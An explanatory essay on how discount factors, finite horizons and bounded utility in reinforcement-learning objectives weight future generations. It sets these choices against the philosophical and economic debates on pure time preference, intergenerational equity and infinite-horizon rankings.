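# Discounting, finite horizons and bounded utility in AI objectives, and what they imply for future generations

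## What do discount factors, horizons and utility bounds do in an AI's objective?

An AI agent's objective is the quantity its designers set it to maximize. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, the objective is usually a sum of numerical rewards collected over time. Designers rarely use this sum unmodified. Many multiply later rewards by a discount factor, which makes them count for less. Some stop adding rewards after a fixed number of steps, called a finite horizon. Others apply a function with a maximum value to the total, which gives a bounded utility.

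Designers usually include discount factors, finite horizons and utility bounds for technical reasons. Infinite sums of reward can diverge, long sums are hard to learn from, and unbounded totals make an agent chase tiny chances of enormous payoffs. If the rewards stand for human welfare, however, each one also determines how much weight the objective gives to people who live later or in very large numbers. Economists and philosophers debated those weights long before machine learning existed.

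### Rewards, returns and the discount factor

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and picks an action, over and over. One round of this is a step. Each action brings a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate result is, such as a point in a video game or a metre of ground covered by a robot. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

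G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Since the agent rarely knows what will happen, it maximises the expected return, which is the average return over possible futures, weighted by their probability. At γ = 1 every reward counts fully, and at γ = 0 only the present one counts. Murphy gives the example of an agent with γ = 0.99 that can collect a prize of 1. The prize adds 0.86 to the return if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent gets a higher return by arriving sooner.

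The textbook reason to discount is to keep the sum of future rewards finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 2, so the undiscounted sum can't be used to rank the two policies. With a discount factor γ below 1, the first stream is worth 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. More generally, if every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy is worth more than 1/(1−γ) (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

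The same fraction is called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that carry most of the weight. For γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the total. A doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a stricter measure, the number of steps that carry all but a chosen small share of the weight. If that share is 1 per cent, the measure is 459 steps for γ = 0.99.

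Discounting also saves computation. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts from a guess at how good each action is in each situation. It repeatedly corrects the guess by looking one step ahead and adding the immediate reward to γ times the best value available next. Chen and colleagues prove that each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the number of passes needed for a given accuracy grows with the effective horizon. The largest error is sure to halve within seven passes at γ = 0.9 and within 69 at γ = 0.99.

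Discounting also affects variance, the noise in what an agent learns from experience. The further ahead a reward lies, the more actions could have caused it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) describes a controller for an engine that burns its fuel in a circulating detonation wave. One version of the controller acts every 10 time units and has a window of 100 units, which fixes γ at 0.9. Acting more often over the same window would make learning harder, because more actions could have caused each reward. According to *AdaGamma* (2026), most deep reinforcement learning methods keep one fixed γ, even though it strongly affects planning, variance and optimisation.

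The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best, so γ is not a neutral numerical aid. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small decision problem with a left and a right branch. The right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5 and falls towards zero as γ approaches 0 or 1. The best policy goes left when γ is very small or very large and right in between, even though the rewards stay the same. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) accordingly treats γ as part of the objective, not of the physical sample interval (the time between readings).

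How far ahead a given γ reaches depends on how long each step lasts. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second reaches about two seconds ahead. With steps of a century, the same γ would reach about two thousand years ahead.

### Stopping the sum

A finite horizon replaces the endless sum with one that has a last step, H:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

A finite horizon suits tasks with a known length, such as a game of exactly forty turns. A sum of finitely many bounded rewards is always finite, so the objective needs no discount factor, as Chen and colleagues note. To plan, the designer sets the value of everything after the last step, H, to zero and works backwards, finding the best action at step H, then the best action at the step before given what follows, and so on to the start. The amount of computation therefore has a limit known in advance.

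Mathematically, a horizon is a severe form of discounting, since both give the reward at each step a weight. A discount factor lowers the weight gradually but never to zero, while a horizon keeps it constant up to step H and makes it zero afterwards. Designers can soften this cutoff with a terminal reward, an extra reward that depends on the state in which the task ends. Without one, nothing after step H can affect the agent's score.

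### Capping the total

A bound works on the size of the sum and ignores its timing. Let N be the total, and let the agent maximise the expected value of

U = 1 − exp(−N/10)

When N is small, U grows almost in proportion to it. U is 0.10 at N = 1, 0.63 at N = 10 and 0.99 at N = 50, and it never reaches 1. The designer picks the scale, which is 10 in this formula, much as they pick γ.

Bounding utility is attractive because it can make an agent less willing to gamble on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure total of 1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 billion. The gamble has an expected total of 10,000, so an agent that maximises the expected total takes it and almost certainly ends up with nothing. Under the formula above, the gamble is worth at most one millionth and the sure total is worth nearly 1, so the agent chooses the sure total.

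The ceiling of 1/(1−γ) on a discounted sum holds only if the reward at each step is at most 1. If a single step can give a reward of a million, the return can exceed a million. Bounded utility and discounting are still linked in theory. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that earlier theorists who assumed bounded utility over all streams of outcomes could derive from it that a discount factor never exceeds 1. His own axioms do not assume this, and they let the factor rise above 1 in places, so long as discounting prevails in the long run.

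### When the rewards stand for people

Discounting, finite horizons and utility bounds matter for future generations only if the reward depends on something about people's lives. A designer who wants such a reward has to decide how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people live at different levels of welfare. Philosophers call a theory that does this a population axiology. The simplest is the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, regardless of when they live. On this view, improving lives and adding good ones both make the world better. The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare instead, and some philosophers hold that adding happy people does not in itself improve anything.

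An undiscounted, unlimited sum of welfare is the total view written as an objective. Discount factors, finite horizons and utility bounds each change that objective, and three hypothetical futures show how. Every person in them has an equally good life, and each century's score is the number of people alive in it, in billions. In future A, 1 billion people live in each of 10 centuries. Future B has the same 1 billion per century but lasts 1,000 centuries. Future C lasts only 10 centuries, with 1,000 billion people in each.

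| Future | Plain total (billions of life-centuries) | γ = 0.9 per century | 10-century horizon | 1 − exp(−N/10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 0.63 |
| B | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | about 1 |
| C | 10,000 | 6,513 | 10,000 | about 1 |

Under the discount factor, B scores about one and a half times as much as A, although it contains a hundred times as many life-centuries. A person in the tenth century counts 39 per cent as much as a person in the first, and a person in the hundredth counts about 1/34,000 as much. The 990 centuries that B has and A lacks add 3.5 points, as much as 3.5 billion extra people in the first century would. C still scores a thousand times as much as A, because the two futures cover the same centuries and γ does not depend on how many people live in each.

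A discount factor of 0.9 per century is mild by engineering standards. A factor of 0.99 per year is much steeper, since it compounds to about 0.37 per century. At that rate the scores of A and B differ by less than one part in 20,000.

With a horizon of 10 centuries, the difference between A and B disappears. An agent with this objective would give up nothing to prevent human extinction at the start of the eleventh century, whereas the discounting agent would give up to 3.5 points. C keeps its thousandfold lead.

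The bounded formula still ranks C above B and B above A, because U always rises with N, so an agent choosing between certain outcomes would behave exactly as the total view recommends. It would choose differently under risk. On the total view, a 0.1 per cent chance of C, with nobody living otherwise, is worth as much as A for certain, and the discounted and finite sums give the same result. The bounded agent would need a 63 per cent chance of C to give up a certain A. It would accept practically no risk to get C instead of B, since B already scores 1 to more than forty decimal places.

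That result doesn't depend on timing. If the people of A lived in the last ten of a thousand centuries instead of the first ten, the bounded score would still be 0.63. The bound lowers B's score relative to A's because B has so many people, and each additional person adds less to the total. Discounting and a horizon lower it because most of B's people live late. Discounting gives later people less weight, and a horizon gives no weight to anyone who lives beyond it.

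### Tool or moral stance

Designers may not intend these weights as a judgment about how much the future matters. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares how several fields treat impatience and finds that reinforcement learning mostly handles the discount factor as a setting that designers choose for computational convenience. Economists can use the same formula, but they usually build a constant rate of pure time preference into their models, which gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later, whoever receives it and however rich they are.

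There is good evidence that many designers use γ as a tool. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), researchers train an agent to adjust the settings of a search algorithm while it runs. Larger discount factors help the agent plan far enough ahead but make its learning less stable, and learning is most reliable at γ = 0.99 with an adjusted reward. The researchers judge the finished policies by how long the algorithm takes to run, without discounting, so the discount helps them reach an undiscounted goal. Pitis also describes the historical motive for fixed discounting as practical, and adds that nobody has established that it suits general use, such as modelling human preferences.

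*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they fix the discount factor, so the designer can't choose it for convenience. The theorem covers preferences over whole histories of what an agent observes and does, and gives the conditions under which a sum of rewards can represent them. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about delay. Under this fifth axiom, if the same extra step is added to the start of two histories, the difference in value between them is multiplied by γ. At γ = 1 the difference stays the same, so the agent is indifferent as to which of the two is delayed. Conversely, an objective with γ = 0.9 expresses a definite preference about delay, whether or not its designer intended one.

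That reading has two limits. The preferences in the theorem concern an agent's observations and actions, so the γ of an engine controller implies nothing about future generations. The theorem also does not show that a designer would endorse the preference on reflection. But the scores in the table do not depend on the designer's intentions, and an agent that maximised the discounted column would trade away the later centuries of B at the rate that column sets. It is unclear when a discount factor, a horizon or a bound in an AI's objective amounts to a moral stance on later and additional people, and when it is only a tool whose effect on them nobody chose.

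## When is a discount factor a judgement about future people?

Designers have four common reasons to set a discount factor γ below 1, and only the first is a judgement about future people. They may have a pure time preference, meaning that they give welfare less weight just because it comes later. They may think the process could end before later rewards arrive. They may expect later people to be richer, so that an extra dollar will do them less good. Or they may only want learning to be stable. All four reasons lead to the same formula, so readers cannot tell from γ alone which one the designer had.

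A γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, which is about 100 seconds for a robot controller that acts once a second and about 100 years for a planner that acts once a year. For the yearly planner, the weight on a reward 1,000 years away is 0.99^1000, or about 1/23,000, so saving one life now scores as much as saving about 23,000 lives in 1,000 years. Small changes to γ also matter. Pitis notes that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless stream of rewards by over 10 per cent.

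### Four reasons for the same number

Under pure time preference, if two people are both certain to exist and have equally good lives, the one who lives later gets less weight just for living later. A designer who intends γ to express this preference would keep it below 1 even if the process were sure to continue, everyone were equally well off and computation were unlimited.

Under the hazard reading, γ is the probability that the process continues for another step. If humanity had a 1 per cent chance of dying out each year, γ would be 0.99 per year, and a life 1,000 years from now would get a weight of about 1/23,000 because that is the chance that anyone is alive then. Anyone who is alive then would still count fully. A designer who means this would base γ on an estimate of the risk, revise it as the evidence changes, and set it to 1 if the risk disappeared. The hazard must also destroy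 the reward. A person's own risk of death is a reason to discount rewards that only she can enjoy, but other people's welfare does not vanish when she dies. For future generations the relevant hazard is extinction, which is much rarer than the death of an individual.

The growth reading comes from economics. Economists use a social discount rate, the lowest riskless return at which a project justifies giving up consumption today. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and economist, gave the standard formula for it in 1928:

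r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, and δ is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which the weight on later utility falls. The growth rate of consumption is g, and consumption can include leisure, health and a clean environment as well as goods. η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At η = 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and at η = 2 it does a quarter as much. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people are twice as rich after 35 years, so at η = 1 an extra dollar does them half as much good. If δ is 0.1 per cent, r is then 2.1 per cent.

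The ηg part of the formula discounts money, not people. Under it, a poor person in the year 2300 has the same claim as an equally poor person today, and if consumption shrinks, g is negative and later dollars count for more. A designer who wants only this kind of discounting would apply it to resources alone and change the rate with the growth forecast. Applying it to a reward that already measures welfare would count the falling value of money twice. A positive δ need not be pure time preference either, because economists sometimes include extinction risk in it. Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent for climate policy on that ground, while William Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent.

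When designers use γ only as a computational aid, it does not reflect a judgement about future people. How they choose and test its value is usually the evidence that they are using it this way, as in the algorithm-tuning experiment described above. If the reward is human welfare, the trained agent may still neglect later people, although nobody decided that it should.

### Why extinction risk belongs in the model of the world

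A hazard inside γ and a hazard in the agent's model of the world can give the same total and still lead to different decisions. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model in which each century of human existence has value v and each carries the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

The future is worth 4v if r is 20 per cent and 999v if r is 0.1 per cent. An agent that ignores extinction but discounts by γ = 1−r per century would compute the same totals.

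Suppose the agent can halve this century's risk, from 20 to 10 per cent, by giving up 0.1v for certain. If extinction is an event in its model, the expected value of the future rises from 4v to 4.5v, so the agent makes the trade. If the risk exists only inside γ, the weights on later centuries are 0.8, 0.64 and so on whatever the agent does, so it would calculate a loss of 0.1v with no gain, and decline. Halving the risk in every century is worth 5v in Thorstad's model, but an agent with a fixed γ would give up nothing for that either.

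The remedy is to add an end state to the model, after which no reward arrives, and to let the agent's actions change the chance of reaching it. The designer must then remove that risk from γ. If a 20 per cent risk is counted in both places, the value of the future falls from 4v to about 1.8v.

A constant γ also can't represent a risk that changes. Some philosophers believe humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and low risk later. If the risk were 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century from then on, the future would be worth about 640v under the formula instead of 4v, and halving this century's risk would be worth about 80v. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a drop is weak, but an agent that models the risk can respond to evidence about it.

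Uncertainty about the size of the hazard has a similar effect. Tannira and Bettencourt show that averaging over many possible hazard rates gives a discount rate that falls with delay, because the futures that last longest are mostly those in which the hazard was low. In one standard case, with an average hazard of 1 per cent a year, their formula gives a reward 1,000 years away a weight of 1/11, whereas a known, constant hazard of 1 per cent would give about 1/22,000.

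The discount factor γ can safely include a hazard that no available action can affect, provided the hazard's size is estimated correctly. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* similarly defends a positive discount rate on utility to allow for outcomes that do not depend on the decision model, and concludes that this rate will usually be smaller than the rates people actually show. Thorstad also separates discounting for uncertainty from pure time preference. He suggests that if extinction risk is high and stays high, people who doubt that the far future should dominate today's decisions may not need to appeal to pure time preference. His argument weakens if the risk falls, whereas pure time preference would reduce the value of the far future even if survival were certain.

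### Deriving discount rates from hazards and growth

Tannira and Bettencourt try to derive discount rates from an agent's circumstances instead of assuming them. They find the same rule in biology, economics and machine learning, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and take it when the two rates are equal. Suppose a reward starts from zero and grows by a fixed amount each year, and the discount rate is 5 per cent a year. The reward grows by 10 per cent in year 10, 5 per cent in year 20 and more slowly after that, so the best time to collect it is year 20.

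In their account, an agent may be impatient because it may die, because the reward may perish, or because the standard against which the reward counts may change. For example, when a population is growing, each later child is a smaller share of the next generation. In the biological version, the discount rate is the population growth rate plus the mortality rate, with no psychology involved. They also apply the rule to retirement, weighing wage growth against the rising risk of death, and get retirement ages between 62 and 67. These are close to those in the United States, although the assumed risk of death at 65 (0.7 per cent a year) is below the 1 to 1.6 per cent in life tables.

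They show that only the difference between the two rates affects the choice, so an agent that expects rewards to grow slowly behaves just like one that discounts steeply. This makes an agent's motive hard to infer from its behaviour. An agent that takes a small reward now may care little about later rewards, or it may expect the larger reward to be lost. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary the hazard and the growth of the reward separately. An AI system's γ may likewise be only one of several causes of its short-sighted behaviour.

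The derivation does not settle the moral question, because it explains only when impatience serves the agent's own ends. In the biological model, for example, lowering mortality after reproductive age has no value because it adds no offspring, but few people would conclude that the lives of the old do not matter. Tannira and Bettencourt also acknowledge that they consider a single agent, take the discount function as given in most of their examples, and leave out risks that strike everyone at once, which would include extinction. They note that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in people and animals.

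### The case against pure time preference

Once risk and wealth are accounted for separately, the dispute is about δ alone. Many philosophers think it should be zero. Henry Sidgwick rejected pure time preference in 1874 and Ramsey did so in 1928, and John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, agreed with them. Their case has three premises:

1. A positive rate of pure time preference gives some people's welfare less weight only because they live later.
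2. Giving one person's welfare less weight than another's requires a morally relevant difference between them.
3. The date at which someone lives is not such a difference.

If all three are true, pure time preference is unjustified. The first is nearly true by definition. For the third, the philosopher Simon Caney argues that living later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, compares time with space. We often have stronger duties to people who live near us, such as our families, but nobody proposes discounting the effects of our acts by some percentage per yard.

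Parfit mainly tries to explain why discounting nonetheless seems reasonable. He examines six arguments for it and finds that each supports something other than a discount for time. One is that distant effects are less likely to happen. He replies that we should then discount for probability. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts as much as about 285 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit's figure of more than a billion is too high.) Someone might reasonably believe that a cure for radiation sickness will make the later deaths very unlikely, but that doesn't mean they would matter less if they happened. Another argument is that later people will be richer. He replies that the discount should then depend on wealth, since some later people may be poor.

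A third argument is that early benefits can be reinvested. Parfit answers that many benefits are consumed instead. If an airport destroys beautiful countryside, the people who would have enjoyed it next year could not have invested that enjoyment. Another argument is that a democracy should follow its voters, who care less about the distant future. Parfit replies that what a majority wants does not show what is right. The remaining arguments, which appeal to our special ties to our descendants and to the sacrifices we would have to make if we did not discount the future, are the strongest. *Against the Social Discount Rate*, a 1992 paper by Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen, repeats the discussion of special ties.

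Parfit concludes that a discount rate is at most a crude rule of thumb, because it combines considerations that vary independently. His argument against using one constant γ for all of them is persuasive, but it does not show that there is no good reason to care more about nearer generations.

### Partiality towards nearer generations

The best-developed defence of pure time preference involves rejecting premise 2. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen points out that he cares more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. His reason is his relationship to her, which other people do not share. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative. Premise 2 leaves them out because it covers only differences between the two people themselves, not differences in how each is related to the person choosing.

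Mogensen applies this to generations. Common-sense morality lets people favour their children, and their grandchildren somewhat less. The extra concern declines as relatedness declines with each generation, and the result looks like a positive δ. He calls this discounting for kinship, though the relationships need not be biological.

One of Parfit's two objections was that special ties do not matter when we inflict grave harm. A government that expects its nuclear tests to kill people should not move them to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners die instead of citizens. Mogensen replies that ties do matter when we inflict harm. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would hesitate if the one were their own child. He adds that large policies change who is born, so people who live centuries later may owe their existence to the policy and,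 on some accounts, cannot be harmed by it.

Parfit's other objection was that the discount must level off, since a remote descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. Mogensen accepts this, so the discount rate must fall over time, which can make a society revise its earlier plans. He thinks such revisions are acceptable in a society because its members are replaced by new people with different loyalties.

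A constant discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year gives a person 500 years away a weight of 1/1,710. Accepting that weight would mean valuing a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen finds excessive. He suggests that the weight should level off and never fall below about 1/500. With a γ of 0.99 per year, the weight drops below 1/500 after about 620 years and keeps falling. Any constant γ below 1 eventually does the same. His argument therefore supports a different kind of discounting from that used in standard AI objectives.

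Reasons for partiality also differ from person to person, and a citizen of a rich country may be no more closely related to the present inhabitants of a poor country than to its future ones. Mogensen answers that some decisions, such as those on climate, belong to the present generation as a whole. He imagines three people drowning: a stranger and one child from each of two parents. The parents can save two of the three, but only by working together. Neither parent alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save both children. In the same way, everyone alive now may together have a reason to favour the next generation. But if we discovered living people on another planet, they would be strangers to all of us, and we would still have to weigh our descendants against them, so the floor of 1/500 still holds.

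Mogensen's argument permits discounting but requires little of it. He thinks people may favour themselves over their descendants but need not, and must favour nearer relatives over more distant ones at least modestly. An AI agent has no children, so the argument could justify a discount in its objective only if the agent acts on behalf of people who do.

### The argument from excessive sacrifice

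Economists more often defend pure time preference by pointing to what its absence would demand. Ramsey himself noticed that his undiscounted model told people to save far more than anyone would normally suggest. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, sets out a simple version in which capital earns a constant return. The best share of output to save is approximately

s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

where r is now the return on capital and δ contains only the risk of extinction. With a return of 4 per cent, δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, each generation should save about 97.5 per cent of its output. Kenneth Arrow, an economist who thought such demands unacceptable, derived a rate of at least two thirds from a related model. Critics object that the simple model leaves out productivity growth that needs no saving, which would lower the figure. But James Mirrlees's more realistic estimates still reached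 50 per cent.

Raising δ solves the problem, but it gives future lives very little weight. Bringing saving down to 25 per cent in this model requires a δ of 3 per cent a year, which makes one life now worth over two million lives 500 years from now. Mogensen calculates that even at 1 per cent, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death for one person today is worth as much as preventing 4 × 10¹⁵ deaths 5,000 years from now.

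Parfit replies that the argument misidentifies our belief. We think that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, not that later benefits matter less. He considers a choice between preventing a minor catastrophe soon and a major one much later. Both require the same sacrifice, so the sacrifice gives no reason to prefer either, but a discount rate can favour preventing the minor one. Mogensen acknowledges that discounting for kinship doesn't help with the savings problem. If the discount factor never falls below 1/500, a large enough future population can still dominate the decision.

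Another proposal is to raise η instead of δ, so that extra consumption for richer descendants counts for less. At η = 2 the model's saving rate falls to about 49 per cent, and at η = 4 to about 24 per cent. However, the same η also applies to people alive today. Mogensen finds that at η = 2, someone who consumes $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to prevent a 1 per cent loss for someone who consumes $360.

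Mogensen prefers Parfit's approach of limiting what morality can require, but finds the limit hard to state. The simplest version lets people count their own welfare k times as much as a stranger's. One estimate is that 10¹⁶ people might live in the future. If so, k would have to exceed 100 million for morality to let someone refuse to give up their life to cut the risk of extinction by just over a millionth of a percentage point. No one has a satisfactory figure for k. But the objection is about how much the present must give up, so a designer who shares it could cap that sacrifice directly, without giving later people less weight.

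### What axioms of choice can justify

A designer might hope to avoid these moral arguments by showing that rational choice requires a fixed γ. Pitis tested a version of this idea with seven axioms for an agent that makes decisions in sequence. The agent ranks prospects, each consisting of a starting situation and a policy to follow from there. The first four axioms are the usual ones of expected utility theory. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that would produce identical behaviour. The sixth requires it to rank plans the same way before and after it acts. The seventh, horizon continuity, requires that as n grows, the value of following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of following the first forever.

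From the first six axioms he derives a rule for the value U of taking action a in state s and following a policy afterwards:

U = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × (expected value of what follows)

R is the immediate reward, and Γ acts as a discount factor that can vary with the state and action. Only the seventh axiom ensures discounting in the long run. A fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but they do not require one.

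In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down but can't climb back up. These values satisfy all the axioms, but no fixed γ can reproduce them in a three-state model. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the agent's best choices would make staying on the high path worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses their true order.

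A fixed γ may still serve as an engineering device. Pitis proves that, for any γ below 1, a designer can find rewards that make the best policy the same as it is under the agent's true preferences. This guarantee covers only the best policy. Real agents fall short of it, and the constructed objective may rank two imperfect policies in the wrong order.

The seventh axiom matters most for future generations. It makes differences that begin only after step n count for less and less as n grows. Pitis assumes this, but a moral argument would have to justify it. He describes the axiom as a mild form of impatience that keeps finite stretches of time meaningful when the future is endless. Someone who thinks a permanent improvement is just as valuable if it begins a million years later would reject the axiom, and would then need a way to compare endless futures without discounting.

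## What must an objective accept if it does not discount?

An agent that doesn't discount has to compare futures that may never end, and it can't do this by adding up rewards. A policy that yields 1 at every step and one that yields 2 at every step both have infinite totals. Yet if each step is one generation and each reward is its total welfare, the second policy gives every generation twice as much welfare. Even a catastrophe that gave the first thousand generations −100 each would leave the second policy's total infinite.

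Economists have therefore looked for ways to compare how totals grow. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, defines three: the long-run average, overtaking and a patient limit, the last of which corresponds to Blackwell optimality in reinforcement learning. All three rank receiving 2 for ever above receiving 1 for ever, but they differ in how they allow an agent to treat particular generations.

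### Average reward

The average reward of a policy is the value that

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n)/n

approaches as n grows. It is a common objective for agents whose task has no natural end. The average runs over time, not over people, so it differs from the average view in population ethics. If a policy permanently doubles the population and everyone lives as well as before, the average reward doubles.

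An agent that maximises long-run average reward is indifferent between a policy that yields 1 at every step and one that yields 0 for a million steps and 1 at every step after that. The second policy's average is 0.5 after two million steps and 0.999 after a billion, and it approaches the first policy's average of 1. If each step is a generation, a million generations lose everything under the second policy and nobody gains. The policies would still tie for any finite number of generations, so the agent could sacrifice them for no benefit, and it would have to sacrifice them for any permanent gain, however small.

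### Overtaking and Blackwell optimality

One future overtakes another if, from some step on, its running total is always higher. By this test the policy that yields 1 from the start is better, because its total stays a million ahead forever. Bowling and colleagues compare an agent's policies in nearly the same way, counting one as at least as good as another if, from some step on, its expected running total is never lower.

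The overtaking criterion still permits very large sacrifices. If the late policy yields 1.001 per step after its million empty steps, its total exceeds the other policy's after about a billion steps, so the agent gives up a million generations for a permanent gain of a thousandth per step. Ramsey's savings problem arises for the same reason, because over an endless future a permanent gain eventually outweighs any finite loss.

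Overtaking also leaves some pairs of futures unranked. Suppose one future repeats the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1 and another repeats 0, 1, 1, 0. The first future's cumulative lead runs 1, 0, −1, 0 and then repeats, so neither future stays ahead.

Another objection is that overtaking and average reward both depend on the order of generations. The futures 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … both contain infinitely many generations at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so each is a rearrangement of the other. Yet the second overtakes the first and has a higher average reward. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) raises this dependence on order as a conceptual problem for overtaking, given Ramsey's reasons for impartiality.

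A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best discounted policy for every γ between some threshold and 1. The mathematician David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962. The designer doesn't have to pick a γ, because the policy must stay best however close γ comes to 1. The policy that yields 1 per step from the start is better at every γ than the one that yields the same reward but starts a million steps late. If the late policy yields 1.001 per step instead, it is worse at γ = 0.99 but better once γ exceeds about 1 − 10⁻⁹. A Blackwell-optimal agent would therefore give up a million steps of reward for a permanent gain of 0.001 per step, too.

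As Zame defines it, the patient limit slightly favors earlier generations, although he lists it among the comparisons that treat generations equally. A future with a single good generation is worth 1 if that generation comes first and γ if it comes second, so the first future ranks higher for every γ below 1. The bias is very weak, because any extra gain to the later generation outweighs it once γ is close enough to 1.

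### Chichilnisky's mixed criterion

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky wanted a criterion under which neither the present nor the future alone decides how outcomes rank. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post that surveys this literature, explains why discounting fails her test. Suppose welfare lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the first generation gets 1 in one future and 0 in another, and the two futures then match for 459 steps, nothing that happens afterwards can reverse their ranking. Average reward has the opposite problem, because no change to finitely many generations can affect it.

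Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, proves that criteria exist which avoid both kinds of dictatorship, and characterises them. They add a part that depends only on the long run to a discounted sum. A simple version is

W = (1−θ)(1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) + θ × (long-run average reward)

The factor 1−γ scales the discounted part so that a constant reward of 1 scores 1. The weight on the long run is θ, which lies between 0 and 1. The table below uses γ = 0.99 and θ = 0.1.

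| First future | Second future | γ = 0.99 alone | Average reward | Overtaking | Blackwell | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for ever | 0 for a million steps, then 1 | first | tie | first | first | first |
| 1 for ever | 0 for a million steps, then 1.001 | first | second | second | second | first |
| 1 for ever | 0 for a million steps, then 20 | first | second | second | second | second |
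| 1, 0, 0, 1, repeated | 0, 1, 1, 0, repeated | first | tie | unranked | first | first |

Under the mixed criterion with these settings, sacrificing a million generations is worthwhile only if the permanent level afterwards exceeds 10. The designer can raise or lower this threshold by changing θ.

There may be no best plan. Suppose the agent can invest once, which lowers welfare from 1 to 0 for 100 generations and then raises it to 1.5 for ever. Investing at once scores 0.64 and never investing scores 1. Waiting 1,000 generations scores about 1.05, because discounting almost eliminates the loss but leaves the long-run gain intact. Waiting longer always scores slightly more, so no date is best, and an agent that replanned every generation would postpone the investment for ever.

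### Koopmans's axioms for discounting

Pitis credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the first axiomatic basis for discounted utility, in 1960. In the version that *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* gives, a ranking of endless futures must meet five conditions:

- Continuity: tiny changes in everyone's welfare do not cause jumps in the ranking.
- Monotonicity: raising welfare never makes a future worse.
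- Weak sensitivity: changing the first generation's welfare can make a future better or worse.
- Stationarity: if two futures start with the same generation, removing it leaves their order unchanged.
- Separability: the ranking of changes to early generations does not depend on the later ones, and the reverse.

Only discounted sums of welfare satisfy all five conditions, so every alternative violates at least one. Average reward violates weak sensitivity. Overtaking and Blackwell optimality violate continuity, because any permanent gain, however small, beats a one-off gain of 1, but a permanent gain of zero does not. The mixed criterion violates stationarity, because removing a shared first generation gives the discounted part more weight relative to the long run. This is why the agent in the example keeps postponing its investment.

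The axioms, including technical-sounding ones such as stationarity and continuity, together force an objective to give later generations less weight. This does not show that discounting is fair, and someone who rejects discounting can treat the result as a reason to doubt one of the axioms.

### The impossibility results

Economists have also asked which rankings are possible if fairness comes first. They usually impose two conditions. Under equal treatment, swapping the welfare of any two generations leaves a future just as good. Under the strong Pareto principle, a future is better if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off. The ranking must also be transitive, and it must be complete, meaning it orders every pair of endless futures.

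Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that a ranking cannot be continuous if it treats generations equally and satisfies strong Pareto. Suppose the first generation has welfare 1, and the rest of the future contains, for every whole number n, a block of n generations at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n−1)/n. If we lower the first generation to 0 and raise everyone in block 100 by 0.01, the same welfare levels are still present, attached to different generations, so equal treatment requires indifference. The same is true if we raise block 1,000 by 0.001 instead, and later blocks make the gains as small as we like. A continuous ranking must therefore remain indifferent when the gains are zero. But then the first generation has fallen from 1 to 0 and no one has gained, so by strong Pareto the future is worse.

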